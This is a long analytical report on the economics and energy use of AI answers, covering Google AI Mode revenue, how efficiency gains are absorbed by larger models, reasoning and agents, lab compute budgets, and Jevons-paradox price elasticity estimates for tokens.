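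Pichai said search revenue grew by 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Growth slowed to 17 per cent in the second quarter and 12 per cent in the third. Schindler said currency movements, not AI Mode, were the largest reason for the third-quarter slowdown. He also pointed to weaker spending by Asian retailers after the EU ended an exemption for low-value parcels, and to the end of the World Cup's boost to advertising. Search still brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter, nearly $7 billion more than a year earlier.

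Google did not disclose how much less it earns from an AI Mode query than from an ordinary search, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). This gap could easily outweigh the fall in serving costs. Cutting the cost of an answer from 0.36 to 0.03 cents saves 0.33 cents, about a fifth of the income from an ordinary search. If an AI Mode query replaces an ordinary search and earns a fifth less, the lost income cancels the saving.

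Schindler responded to this concern by saying that most AI Mode queries are extra ones that people would not otherwise have made. Many come from people still comparing options before buying, and Schindler expects them to earn more over time. An extra query adds to profit as long as it earns more than it costs to answer, even if it earns much less than an ordinary search.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 AI Mode queries are additional and the other 40 each replace an ordinary search that earns Google 1.6 cents. Google loses 40 × 1.6 = 64 cents of income from ordinary search. Leaving aside the small difference in serving costs, it gains overall if the AI Mode queries earn more than 0.64 cents each, which is 40 per cent of what an ordinary search earns.

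The result changes if one conversation replaces several searches. AI Mode queries are much longer than traditional ones, so a user may put into one question what used to take two or three. If each of the 40 replaced two ordinary searches, Google would give up 128 cents, and AI Mode would have to earn 80 per cent as much per query. Schindler's claim is plausible but difficult to check, because Google has not published how it decides which queries are additional.

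The rise in income per query is a forecast. Google is still introducing ads in AI Mode, so income from the feature may well grow. But advertisers may keep paying less for people who are only starting to research a purchase, because fewer of them go on to buy.

### What the companies keep

Price cuts alone don't show how much of a saving the seller kept. OpenAI halved Sol's token prices between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, which brought a million output tokens from $20 to $10. Suppose, hypothetically, that those tokens had cost OpenAI $10 to produce, leaving half of the price to cover everything else. After the price cut, OpenAI would still keep half of the price if the production cost fell to $5, three-quarters if it fell to $2.50, and a quarter if it fell only to $7.50. Customers would see the same price cut in all three cases.

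Prices can also fall because investors are covering the losses. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr suggested that the price curve would be much flatter if it included AI companies' operating losses. But it is hard to judge the size of the subsidy from total losses, because a company can earn a profit on every answer and still lose money if it spends more than that profit on training its next model.

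Total spending on computing also does not show the serving margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the machines that answer prompts, because laboratories use computing for training and research as well as for customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

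Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses, made an operating profit of $11.12 billion on revenue of $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is a margin of 36 per cent, up from about 24 per cent a year earlier. Revenue rose by 103 per cent and costs by about 70 per cent.

The wider margin suggests that Google Cloud kept part of its savings rather than passing them all on. But fixed costs such as staff and software development also take a smaller share of revenue when sales double, so the margin could have widened even if the cost of serving an answer didn't fall. Operating income also covers all of Google Cloud's business, much of which involves no language model.

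Google Cloud's margin is even weaker evidence about search, because Google Cloud's customers pay for what they use, while users don't pay for AI Overviews. Google also reports its search revenue in a separate division, together with YouTube and other services. Outside Google Cloud, Alphabet's operating income rose by about 7 per cent over the year and its revenue by about 11 per cent, based on Xinhua's figures. Those totals also include company-wide costs and experimental businesses, so search may have done better or worse. If cheaper answers added to Google's profit on search, the gain was too small to raise the overall margin outside Google Cloud.

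## How much of the gain goes into larger models and longer answers?

Google moved its search features to larger and newer models while the cost of an AI search answer was falling. Absorption is the part of an efficiency gain that goes into extra computation for each answer.

### Calculating absorption

Compare an answer at two dates. A unit of computation has become cheaper by a factor *G*, each answer needs *A* times as much computation, and the cost of an answer has fallen by a factor *N*. Then

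**N = G ÷ A**

Companies usually publish *N*. Anyone who also knows *A* can multiply the two to get *G*, and

**share absorbed = log A ÷ log G**

In October 2024 Google reported that the cost of an AI Overview had fallen by more than 90 per cent while the model doubled in size. If the fall was exactly 90 per cent and the larger model needed twice the computation, *N* is 10 and *A* is 2. Efficiency therefore rose 20-fold. The larger model absorbed a factor of 2, and a factor of 10 remained as a lower cost:

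log 2 ÷ log 20 = 0.30 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 23 per cent

The formula uses logarithms because efficiency gains multiply. A 20-fold gain is about 4.3 doublings, and the larger model used up one of them. If the cost fell by 95 per cent instead of 90, the efficiency gain was 40-fold and the larger model absorbed 19 per cent of it.

The share looks much smaller when measured in money. An answer that once cost 100 units would have cost 5 if Google had kept the old model, but it cost 10 with the new one. The larger model therefore used up 5 of the 95 units that Google could have saved, or about 5 per cent. But it also doubled the cost of each answer compared with keeping the old model.

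Absorption can be negative, meaning that energy per prompt falls by more than efficiency improves. If a company moves its typical prompt to a smaller model that needs a tenth of the computation, a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt requires only a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. Something like this may have happened to the median Gemini prompt between 2024 and 2025.

### Does doubling the model double the computation?

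The 23 per cent figure assumes that computation grew in proportion to the model's size. But Google could have doubled the model's total parameters by adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model, without using more of them for each token. It could also have changed the length of the summaries. The table shows how much the result depends on these choices. Every row uses the same 90 per cent fall in cost.

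| What changed | Computation per answer | Efficiency gain | Share absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More experts, same number active | 1× | 10-fold | 0% |
| Slightly more computation per token | 1.3× | 13-fold | 10% |
| Twice the computation per token | 2× | 20-fold | 23% |
| Twice the computation per token, answers 50% longer | 3× | 30-fold | 32% |

Total size is a poor guide to computation in mixture-of-experts models, as the measurements on Qwen models showed. The number of active parameters is a better measure, but still a weak one. Yang and Armour ranked open-weight models by energy use. The rank correlation with that ranking, which would be 1 for an identical ranking, was between 0.28 and 0.52 for active parameters and between 0.70 and 0.79 for the number of tokens generated. Answer length therefore tracks energy use more closely than model size does. Google's 2024 statement did not cover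 answer length.

### Newer models behind the same feature

Google has since changed the models behind its search features again. In February 2026 Pichai said that Gemini 3 let AI Mode search the web more deeply and generate interactive pages. Both probably need more computation than a plain text answer. In July he reported that an AI Mode response cost less than at any time since launch, even though Google had added more advanced features.

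If those features raised the computation per response, Google's efficiency improved by more than the cost fell. Google has published neither the increase in computation nor the size of the fall in cost, so the share of the gain absorbed by extra computation in AI Mode is unknown. Gemini 3 Pro processed three times as many tokens a day as Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Pichai, but this doesn't settle the question because the increase could come from longer answers, more users or both.

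### Reasoning tokens

Users often see only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, but the company still has to generate every reasoning token. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector work, reasoning tokens made up an average of half the output of seven reasoning models. The share ranged from 9.5 per cent for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model to 88.9 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

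The most direct way to measure the extra energy is to run the same model with reasoning on and off. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) did this on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, turning reasoning on raised the model's average output from 5,991 to 10,506 tokens and the energy per problem from 178 to 313 kilojoules. The increase was much smaller on an easier set of problems, where output rose from 1,488 to 1,800 tokens. With reasoning off, the model evidently still did much of its working in the visible answer.

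Energy per token barely changed in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, while Yang and Armour found that late tokens in a long answer used several times as much energy as early ones. The two studies probably ran their chips differently. The GPUs in the first study used about 17.5 joules per token, over 50 times as much as a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model used when reasoning in large batches. If those GPUs handled few requests at once, long answers would have had little effect on batch size, unlike in a busy commercial service.

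Small models can use a lot of energy when they reason at length. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) tested models on consumer hardware and found that one with only 0.8 billion parameters used about ten times as much energy per prompt as similar models, because it reasoned by default.

| Study | Comparison | Energy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Armour | 44 pairs, same model on and off | 3.7× on average |
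| *Where Does the Energy Go?* | Same model, competition mathematics | 1.8× |
| *Where Does the Energy Go?* | Same model, easier mathematics | 1.2× |
| *MÖVE* | Three pairs of different models | 1.7×, 3.7× and 14.3× |
| *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* | 0.8-billion-parameter model and similar ones | About 10× |

The last two rows are weaker evidence about reasoning itself, because the models also differ in other ways. In the *MÖVE* pair with the 14.3-fold difference, the reasoning model was also larger.

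The extra energy often brings only a small improvement. In Yang and Armour's 44 pairs, reasoning raised the average score across seven benchmarks by a median of 4.5 points, and eight models did worse with it, some because they reached the output limit before finishing. Models that scored poorly without reasoning tended to gain most. In each of the three hardware classes, a model with reasoning off came within five points of the best score while using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy. A search service that uses reasoning only for hard questions can therefore keep much of the savings that reasoning would otherwise use up.

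### Heavy queries and the median

Selective use of reasoning also explains how the median can fall while heavy queries take a growing share of the energy. *Where Do the Joules Go?* reports an average of 184 joules (0.05 Wh) for a conversational reply without reasoning and 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh) for a hard problem with reasoning. The table applies these figures to a hypothetical service that halves the energy of both kinds of answer in a year, while the share of queries that use reasoning grows from 2 to 10 per cent.

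| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Energy without reasoning | 184 J | 92 J |
| Energy with reasoning | 4,625 J | 2,313 J |
| Queries with reasoning | 2% | 10% |
| Median energy per query | 184 J | 92 J |
| Mean energy per query | 273 J | 314 J |
| Share of energy used by reasoning | 34% | 74% |

In this example, efficiency doubles but the average computation per answer grows by a factor of 2.3, so the service needs 15 per cent more energy for the same number of queries. Absorption is therefore more than 100 per cent. The median energy per query still halves, because the middle query never uses reasoning.

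The larger the efficiency gain, the more reasoning a service can add without using more energy than before. For a service that started with no reasoning, a tenfold gain would be cancelled out once about 37 per cent of queries used reasoning that took 25 times as much computation as the other queries. If reasoning took only 3.7 times as much, the service could use it for every query and still cut energy per query 2.7-fold.

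### Longer questions and more searches

AI Mode queries may be three times as long as traditional searches, but processing the extra words takes almost no energy. Krupp and colleagues' equation gives 0.45 Wh for a 500-token answer based on 10,000 tokens of web pages. Lengthening the question from 5 to 15 tokens adds about 0.0001 Wh, or 0.02 per cent, while making the answer 100 tokens longer adds 0.065 Wh, or 15 per cent.

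Longer questions tend to ask for more. Someone who types "hotels Lisbon" may be content with a list, but someone who adds a budget, dates and a child's age expects a comparison, which takes more searching and a longer reply. Google has not published how answer length changes with question length.

Background searches can add more energy, depending on how the service organises them. The equation gives these results for a question that sets off five searches, each returning 10,000 tokens of text:

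- One model run reads all 50,000 tokens and writes a 500-token answer. This takes 1.0 Wh, a little over twice as much as with one search.
- Five runs each read the results of one search and write a 500-token summary, and a sixth run combines the summaries. This takes 2.6 Wh, nearly six times as much as with one search.

In a commercial service, batching would lower both totals and narrow the gap between them, because it saves more on writing than on reading. A company could also use a small model for the summaries or pass on only a few short passages from each page.

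Images add computation too. In February, Pichai said that nearly one in six AI Mode queries used voice or images. By October, Kanchwala reports, one in five used voice, images or documents, a slightly broader category. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Qwen models used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token when the input included an image. If all of that fifth were image queries, average energy per token would be 2 to 84 per cent higher than with text alone. The true increase is probably towards the lower end, since a spoken question or a short document may need little extra computation.

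### Research agents

A research agent is a program in which a language model searches, reads the results and chooses its next search, often for several minutes, before writing a report. Pichai said in July 2026 that Google was adding agents to Search. These agents can use far more energy than a single answer, partly because the text the model has to process grows with every step.

An agent might work in 20 steps, reading 5,000 new tokens and writing 300 at each one. If the model reprocesses all the earlier pages at every step, Krupp and colleagues' equation gives a total of about 18 Wh, 41 times the energy of the 0.45 Wh answer. With a key-value cache, the model reads each page only once, which halves the total to about 9 Wh, still 20 times as much as the single answer.

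Yang and Armour measured how much models gain from working longer, though they tested mathematics and programming problems rather than web research. They raised the output limit for four reasoning models from the 32,000 tokens used in the main tests to as many as 128,000. Scores on the AIME problems rose by 7 to 25 points, and energy use rose by a factor of 1.1 to 6.1. In the last doubling of the limit, one extra point took 1 Wh with Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and 239 Wh with GLM-5.3-Flash. A company that lets every agent run to its limit could therefore use a lot of energy for very small improvements.

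Chips and serving software are getting better at running AI agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work. But if an agent takes 20 times as much energy as an ordinary answer, a service that previously ran no agents would use up a 1.8-fold gain once agents handled about 4 per cent of its queries.

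### The structural Jevons model

Falling prices may encourage companies to build services that use more tokens. Zhang and Zhang (2026) model this effect mathematically in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* and call it the structural Jevons paradox. In their model, a few companies sell tokens, and many smaller firms buy them to build services. Each buyer chooses how complex to make its service, from a single prompt to an agent that reasons in many steps and uses tools.

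For example, a firm might be able to complete a task with 1,000 tokens, or use 10,000 tokens to get a better result that earns it 3 cents more. At 0.5 cents per 1,000 tokens, the better result costs an extra 4.5 cents, so the firm uses 1,000 tokens and spends 0.5 cents. If the price halves, the extra cost falls to 2.25 cents, so the firm switches to 10,000 tokens and spends 2.5 cents, five times as much as before. If the better result earned only 2 cents more, the firm would keep using 1,000 tokens and its spending would halve.

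Zhang and Zhang replace the two designs with a continuous measure of complexity, *d*. The usefulness of the AI and the tokens needed for each unit of output both rise with complexity:

**usefulness = 1 + φ × d^ν**, with ν between 0 and 1

**tokens per unit of output = 1 + ξ × d**

Each extra step of complexity therefore uses as many tokens as the one before but adds less usefulness. A firm adds complexity until the next step would cost more than it earns, so it adds more when tokens become cheaper. Total token use then rises because firms produce more and each unit of output takes more tokens. Spending increases if token use grows by a larger factor than the price falls.

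Zhang and Zhang prove that spending will rise if firms increase complexity enough when prices fall, but the proof cannot show whether real firms do so. They then simulate four sellers and an initial 50 buyers, halving the price of tokens after five years. In the simulation, reasoning depth then rises by 45 per cent, memory by 38 per cent and the use of tools by 25 per cent. They report an elasticity of 1.42, meaning that token use rises by 1.42 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price.

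The paper says that the simulation "empirically validates" the paradox, but it contains no data on what firms bought before and after a price cut. Some parameters come from published research and estimates, but the parameter tables give no values for φ and ν, which determine how much a firm gains from a more complex design. The robustness checks vary other parameters and mostly examine whether one seller comes to dominate the market. They don't test whether spending still rises with different values of φ and ν.

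Whether spending rises at all depends on how Zhang and Zhang calculated the elasticity. If they measured percentage changes from the old values, a 50 per cent price cut would increase token use by 71 per cent, and spending would fall to 0.5 × 1.71 = 0.86 of its old level. But they call their figure an arc elasticity, which normally measures both changes against the midpoint between the old and new values. Token use would then rise to 2.8 times its old level, and spending would rise by about 40 per cent. The midpoint method fits their conclusion, but the formula printed in the paper doesn't show which method they used.

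When OpenAI halved its token prices between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, the average cost of a task in Artificial Analysis's tests fell by 47 per cent, so any extra token use by the newer model offset very little of the price cut. But those tests use the same tasks for every model, so they cannot show whether customers responded by building more complex services.

The mechanism also works differently in free search, where users never see a token price. Google both produces the tokens and decides how many to use for each answer. When the cost per token falls, Google has a reason to add searches or reasoning, as long as the better answer brings in enough advertising or keeps users from leaving. AI Mode's cost per response fell to its lowest level, which suggests that Google had not put all of its efficiency gain into such additions by July 2026.

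### From serving to training

Chips that a company no longer needs for serving can train its next model instead. This would not raise the company's figure for the cost of an answer, because companies leave training out of that figure. The best evidence is how AI laboratories divide their computing budgets between serving and research and development (R&D), which includes training.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's spending on R&D computing at about $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference that year. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that inference took 40 per cent of OpenAI's computing. Its figures for Anthropic in 2025, also from press reports, are $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference.

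The newest figures come from Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its planned stock market listing. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) estimates that most of this spending went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

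| Company and period | R&D computing | Serving | Serving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | About 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | About 40% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | About 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than $3.0 billion | Less than a third |

Anthropic's figures are consistent with a shift in spending from serving models to R&D. In 2025 it spent about 60 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.286 billion, it spent less than about 18 cents per dollar. At the 2025 rate, serving would have cost $9.8 billion, more than the company's total computing bill. But the 2025 figures come from press reports and the 2026 figures from a filing, so they may not cover the same expenses. The ratio would also fall if customers paid more for each unit of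 computation, even with no gain in efficiency.

Savings on serving are also small compared with the new money going into computing. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If serving took 40 per cent of the 2025 budget and became ten times as efficient with no growth in traffic, it would free 36 per cent of that year's computing, while the larger budget adds about 200 per cent. Anthropic doesn't depend on such savings, since it still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

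Companies use most of their R&D computing for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research, rather than for the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of those final runs from the amount of computation each model needed, the rent for a GPU and how fully the developers used their chips. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of R&D computing at OpenAI, and for 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The estimates have wide margins of error, and about 40 per cent of MiniMax's training cost comes from a rough estimate for one video model. Even so, a company that moves chips from serving to R&D will probably use most of them for experiments rather than for training a larger model.

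Reasoning models make the line between serving and training less clear. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and the developers adjust its parameters to favour those that succeed. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) compared two versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the developers processed 18.7 billion tokens for the reasoning version, 33 times the 564 million for the standard one. Generating the attempts took 87 per cent of the energy used in the training steps specific to the reasoning version.

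That work is almost the same as answering users' questions, so better batching or faster chips also reduce its cost. A lab can use the savings to generate more attempts or longer ones. Olmo 3's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

Google has several other uses for any chips that search no longer needs. Pichai said in July 2026 that the company was still short of computing capacity and that demand from developers and businesses was growing. It had also begun its most ambitious training run yet, for Gemini 4. He did not say how Google divides its chips among search, cloud customers and training.

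## When does cheaper use lead to higher total use?

In *The Coal Question* (1865), a book about how long Britain's coal would last, the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase coal use. Many people expected them to make the coal last longer, which Jevons called "a confusion of ideas", writing that "the very contrary is the truth". *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) quotes the passage and applies it to AI.

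Jevons used the blast furnace as an example. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmakers' profits rise and attract new investment. The price of iron then falls and people buy more of it. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that they burn more coal in total than before. In Scotland, coal use per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former level, yet total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold.

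Railways and a growing population would have increased demand for iron even without better furnaces, so the Scottish figures don't show how much of the extra coal use came from the gain in efficiency. The same problem arises with AI, whose use is growing for many reasons besides its falling cost.

### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that is lost because cheaper use leads to more use. If a better chip should save 100 kWh but electricity use falls by only 70 kWh, the rebound is 30 per cent. If the rebound exceeds 100 per cent, total use rises, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox. In *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox*, Fix (2024) argues that society as a whole tends to consume more as efficiency improves, while accepting that a driver who buys a car that is twice as efficient may burn half as much petrol.

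Direct rebound is extra use of the same service, as when people ask more questions because AI search has become faster. Indirect rebound comes from new uses that lower costs make possible, such as a small shop adding AI search to its website. Many economists also count the energy used to make whatever people buy with the money they save. Economy-wide rebound works through prices and growth. If cheap AI makes firms more productive, they may expand and use more energy for things unrelated to computing.

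Google could, in principle, measure direct rebound in search from its own query counts. Its records wouldn't include the shop's new service if the service ran on another company's servers. Estimating economy-wide rebound requires a model of how the economy would have developed without the efficiency gain, so the estimate depends heavily on assumptions.

### The condition for higher total energy use

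Suppose that the energy needed for an answer falls by a factor *g*, after counting any extra computation that the company adds. The cost falls by the same factor and the company passes on the whole saving, so the price also falls by *g*. If the price elasticity of demand is constant at *ε*, the number of answers rises by a factor of *g*^*ε*. Each answer uses 1/*g* as much energy, so

**new total energy ÷ old total energy = g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1)**

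Total energy use falls if *ε* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Without any extra use, the gain would save a fraction 1 − 1/*g* of the energy. It actually saves 1 − *g*^(*ε* − 1), and comparing the two gives

**rebound = (g^ε − 1) ÷ (g − 1)**

For a tenfold gain in efficiency, the results are:

| Elasticity | Number of answers | Total energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Down 90% | 0% |
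| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | Down 68% | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged | 100% |
| 1.2 | 15.8 times as many | Up 58% | 165% |

For very small efficiency gains, the rebound roughly equals the elasticity, so an elasticity of 0.5 means a rebound of about 50 per cent. At the same elasticity, a tenfold gain gives a rebound of 24 per cent. When the elasticity is above 1, the rebound grows with the size of the gain. At 1.2, doubling efficiency gives a rebound of 130 per cent, and a tenfold gain gives 165 per cent.

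If the company keeps part of the saving, demand must be more elastic for total energy use to rise. For example, if energy per answer falls tenfold but the price only halves, total energy use rises only if the number of answers grows more than tenfold. That requires a price elasticity above about 3.3 (2^3.3 ≈ 10).

With full pass-through, total spending changes by the same factor as total energy, so evidence about spending on tokens also applies to energy use. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) formalizes the condition under which total spending rises. It predicts that demand for AI inference will have an elasticity above 1 because lower prices make new applications worthwhile, but it does not base this on an estimate.

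### Estimates for model tokens

The most careful estimate comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy tokens from hundreds of models through one connection. Several companies often sell the same open-weight model there at different prices, so researchers can compare prices for the same model.

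Comparing all models on the same date gave an elasticity of 0.55. This is probably too low, because better models cost more and also attract more users, which hides part of the effect of price. Allowing for lasting differences between models raised the estimate to 1.08. The preferred estimate, 1.11, comes from comparing sellers of the same model on the same day and allowing for lasting differences between sellers. It is based on 32,539 daily observations. Its standard error of 0.22 implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity could be above or below 1.

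It also measures something different from the elasticity in the formula. Imagine ten companies that each sell 100 million tokens a day of the same model. One cuts its price by 10 per cent and sells 11 million more, but 9 million of those come from customers of the other nine. If all ten cut their prices, no company takes customers from the others, and each sells only about 2 million more. The elasticity is about 1.1 for one seller and 0.2 for the market.

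Demirer and colleagues interpret their result as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run. OpenRouter can choose the seller for a customer, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from its software rather than customers' decisions. The researchers add that firms may need a long time to decide how to use language models. Years of falling prices could then raise use much more than a price change from one day to the next.

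*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper from New York University, used 27 weeks of data from the same marketplace. The price of an individual model hardly ever changed, so Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products and tracked the average price customers paid for each group. The preferred estimate of the elasticity was 0.78, which assumes that the whole market is twice as large as the use observed on OpenRouter. If the market is assumed to be only one and a half times as large, the estimate is 1.10, so changing this assumption alone moves the result across the threshold of 1.

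Lisk's figures also include switching. In the preferred model, the effect of cutting every price by the same percentage is the price coefficient multiplied by the share of the market outside OpenRouter:

0.211 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11

This is far below 0.78, but it isn't strong evidence of a low market-wide elasticity. Lisk assumed the outside share, and the method removes any growth common to all products in a given week.

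Use can grow quickly without price cuts on existing models. In the data, weekly use tripled from 3.23 to 9.89 trillion tokens over the half-year, while the prices of individual models barely changed. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price per token also stayed fairly stable throughout 2025, because customers moved to better models as the old level of performance became cheaper.

OpenRouter's own analysis, *State of AI* (2026), finds a much lower elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. It compares price and total use across models, and a 10 per cent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. The comparison does not adjust for quality. Very cheap, weak models attract few customers, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was among the most used at nearly $2 per million tokens. The study does not claim that the price difference caused the difference in use, and its figure is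 little evidence of how use would change if a given model became cheaper.

### Discounts and spending data

OpenRouter sold two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, at half price from 27 July to 14 August 2026. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20 per cent for Terra and 80 per cent for Luna. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the list-price cuts to efficiency gains. For most of the discount period, OpenRouter's customers therefore paid 60 per cent less for Terra and 90 per cent less for Luna than before.

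OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that, after price cuts, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, whose price stayed the same, rose only 11 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures give elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

Most of that response was probably users switching from other models. The two models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose about elevenfold, from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent, while their combined use rose at most 13.8-fold. Total use on the marketplace therefore grew by at most about a quarter, and some of that growth would have happened without a discount.

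OpenRouter's prices for Terra and Luna doubled when the discount ended on 15 August, but over the next six days customers used 38 per cent more of the models' tokens a day than during the discount. The models had been on sale only since 9 July, and many customers were presumably still moving work to them. An elasticity calculated from a few weeks of data on a new model therefore mixes the effect of price with that of ordinary adoption.

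Spending data from companies have the same problem over longer periods. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, Tunguz (2026) cites a panel of customers of Ramp, an expense-management company. Their token use grew 11.1-fold and their spending 4.7-fold, which implies that the average price per token fell by 58 per cent, although Tunguz gives 43 per cent. The elasticity would be 2.8 if the lower price had caused all of the growth, but companies also bought more tokens because models had improved and more of their staff had started using them.

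The latest reports disagree about spending. Rogelberg (June 2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reported an economist's warning that cheaper tokens were leading companies to spend more. Kedrosky (November 2026), in *Chart of the Day*, wrote that new OpenRouter data showed spending levelling off and elasticity falling towards zero. Level spending and near-zero elasticity are hard to reconcile if prices are still falling, because spending would fall almost as fast as prices with an elasticity near zero, and level spending would imply an elasticity of about 1. Both can be true if the average price paid is also level, or if new customers are making up for the lower prices.

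Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, also argues that token volume is growing about as fast as prices are falling. This implies an elasticity of about 1 if lower prices are the only reason for the growth.

| Source | What it compares | Implied elasticity | Main problem as a market-wide figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Sellers of the same model on the same day | 1.11 | Includes switching between sellers |
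| Lisk | Groups of models from week to week | 0.78 or 1.10 | Includes switching; depends on assumed market size |
| *State of AI* | Different models | 0.05–0.07 | Ignores differences in quality |
| OpenRouter, Terra | Before and during a discount | About 1.9 | Mostly switching; new model |
| OpenRouter, Luna | Before and during a discount | About 1.1 | Mostly switching; new model |
| Tunguz | Company spending over time | About 2.8 | Credits price with all growth |

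The short-run elasticity for the whole market is probably below 1, since the best estimate is close to 1 and includes switching between sellers. The long-run elasticity matters more for total energy use, but nobody has a good estimate of it. Zhang and Zhang's figure of 1.42 comes from a simulation.

### Why the formula fits AI search badly

The elasticity formula includes a price, but people don't pay to use Google Search. They mainly spend time. If a search takes 30 seconds and the user values time at $20 an hour, that time is worth about 17 cents. Serving the answer costs Google perhaps 0.03 cents. Even if users had to pay that amount, a tenfold reduction would lower the total cost of a search, including the value of their time, by less than 0.2 per cent. Users are much more likely to respond to a faster or better answer than to a cheaper one.

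Google decides when an AI Overview appears. As answers get cheaper to produce, it can afford to show them for queries that bring in little money, so the number of AI answers can rise sharply even if users pay the same and type the same queries.

Growth from adding AI answers to more searches stops once every search has one. If energy per answer falls tenfold while Google extends AI answers from a fifth of searches to all of them, the number of answers grows fivefold and their total energy use halves. If Google starts from a twentieth of searches, the number grows twentyfold and the total doubles. Any further growth has to come from more searches or more computation per answer.

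The formula also holds only if cost falls by the same proportion as energy, but electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of serving an answer. A chip that used a tenth of the electricity but otherwise cost the same to buy and run would lower the total cost by 9 per cent. With full pass-through and an elasticity of 1.2, use would grow by 12 per cent and total energy would still fall by 89 per cent. Total energy would rise only if the elasticity exceeded 24.

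Google's 33-fold reduction in energy per query came mainly from using less machine time. This also lowers hardware costs, so it can increase use much more than saving electricity alone.

### When chips or power are scarce

A company with more demand than it can serve will immediately use any capacity it saves, even if lower prices would attract no new customers. Pichai said in July 2026 that Google was still short of computing capacity. In *There’s not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes similar remarks from other companies. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called the company's existing demand for 2028 "striking", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that cloud GPUs were sold out.

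*Position*, the paper on evaluating AI serving, describes the limit with a formula. Leaving out idle time,

**tokens per second = the smaller of (computing capacity ÷ computation per token) and (power for computing ÷ energy per token)**

A hypothetical data centre has 80 megawatts for its computing equipment, and its models use 2 joules per token. That is enough power for 40 million tokens a second. Its chips could produce 50 million, so power limits its output. The table shows what happens after two kinds of improvement, if customers want all the tokens it can produce.

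| | Limit set by chips | Limit set by power | Output | Power used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 million/s | 40 million/s | 40 million/s | 80 MW |
| Half the energy per token | 50 million/s | 80 million/s | 50 million/s | 50 MW |
| Half the energy and half the computation | 100 million/s | 80 million/s | 80 million/s | 80 MW |

If the energy per token halves but the computation per token stays the same, the chips become the limit on output and the data centre uses less power. If both halve, the data centre produces twice as many tokens with the same power. The rebound is then exactly 100 per cent, so no energy is saved, but total energy use can't rise until the company gets more power.

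Over several years, efficiency can also change how many data centres companies build. When each megawatt produces twice as many tokens, a new data centre may earn more, which encourages construction. But if the extra tokens satisfy demand or lower prices enough, companies may need fewer new sites. The outcome depends partly on the long-run elasticity, which measures how much more customers buy as prices fall.

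### The debate about AI

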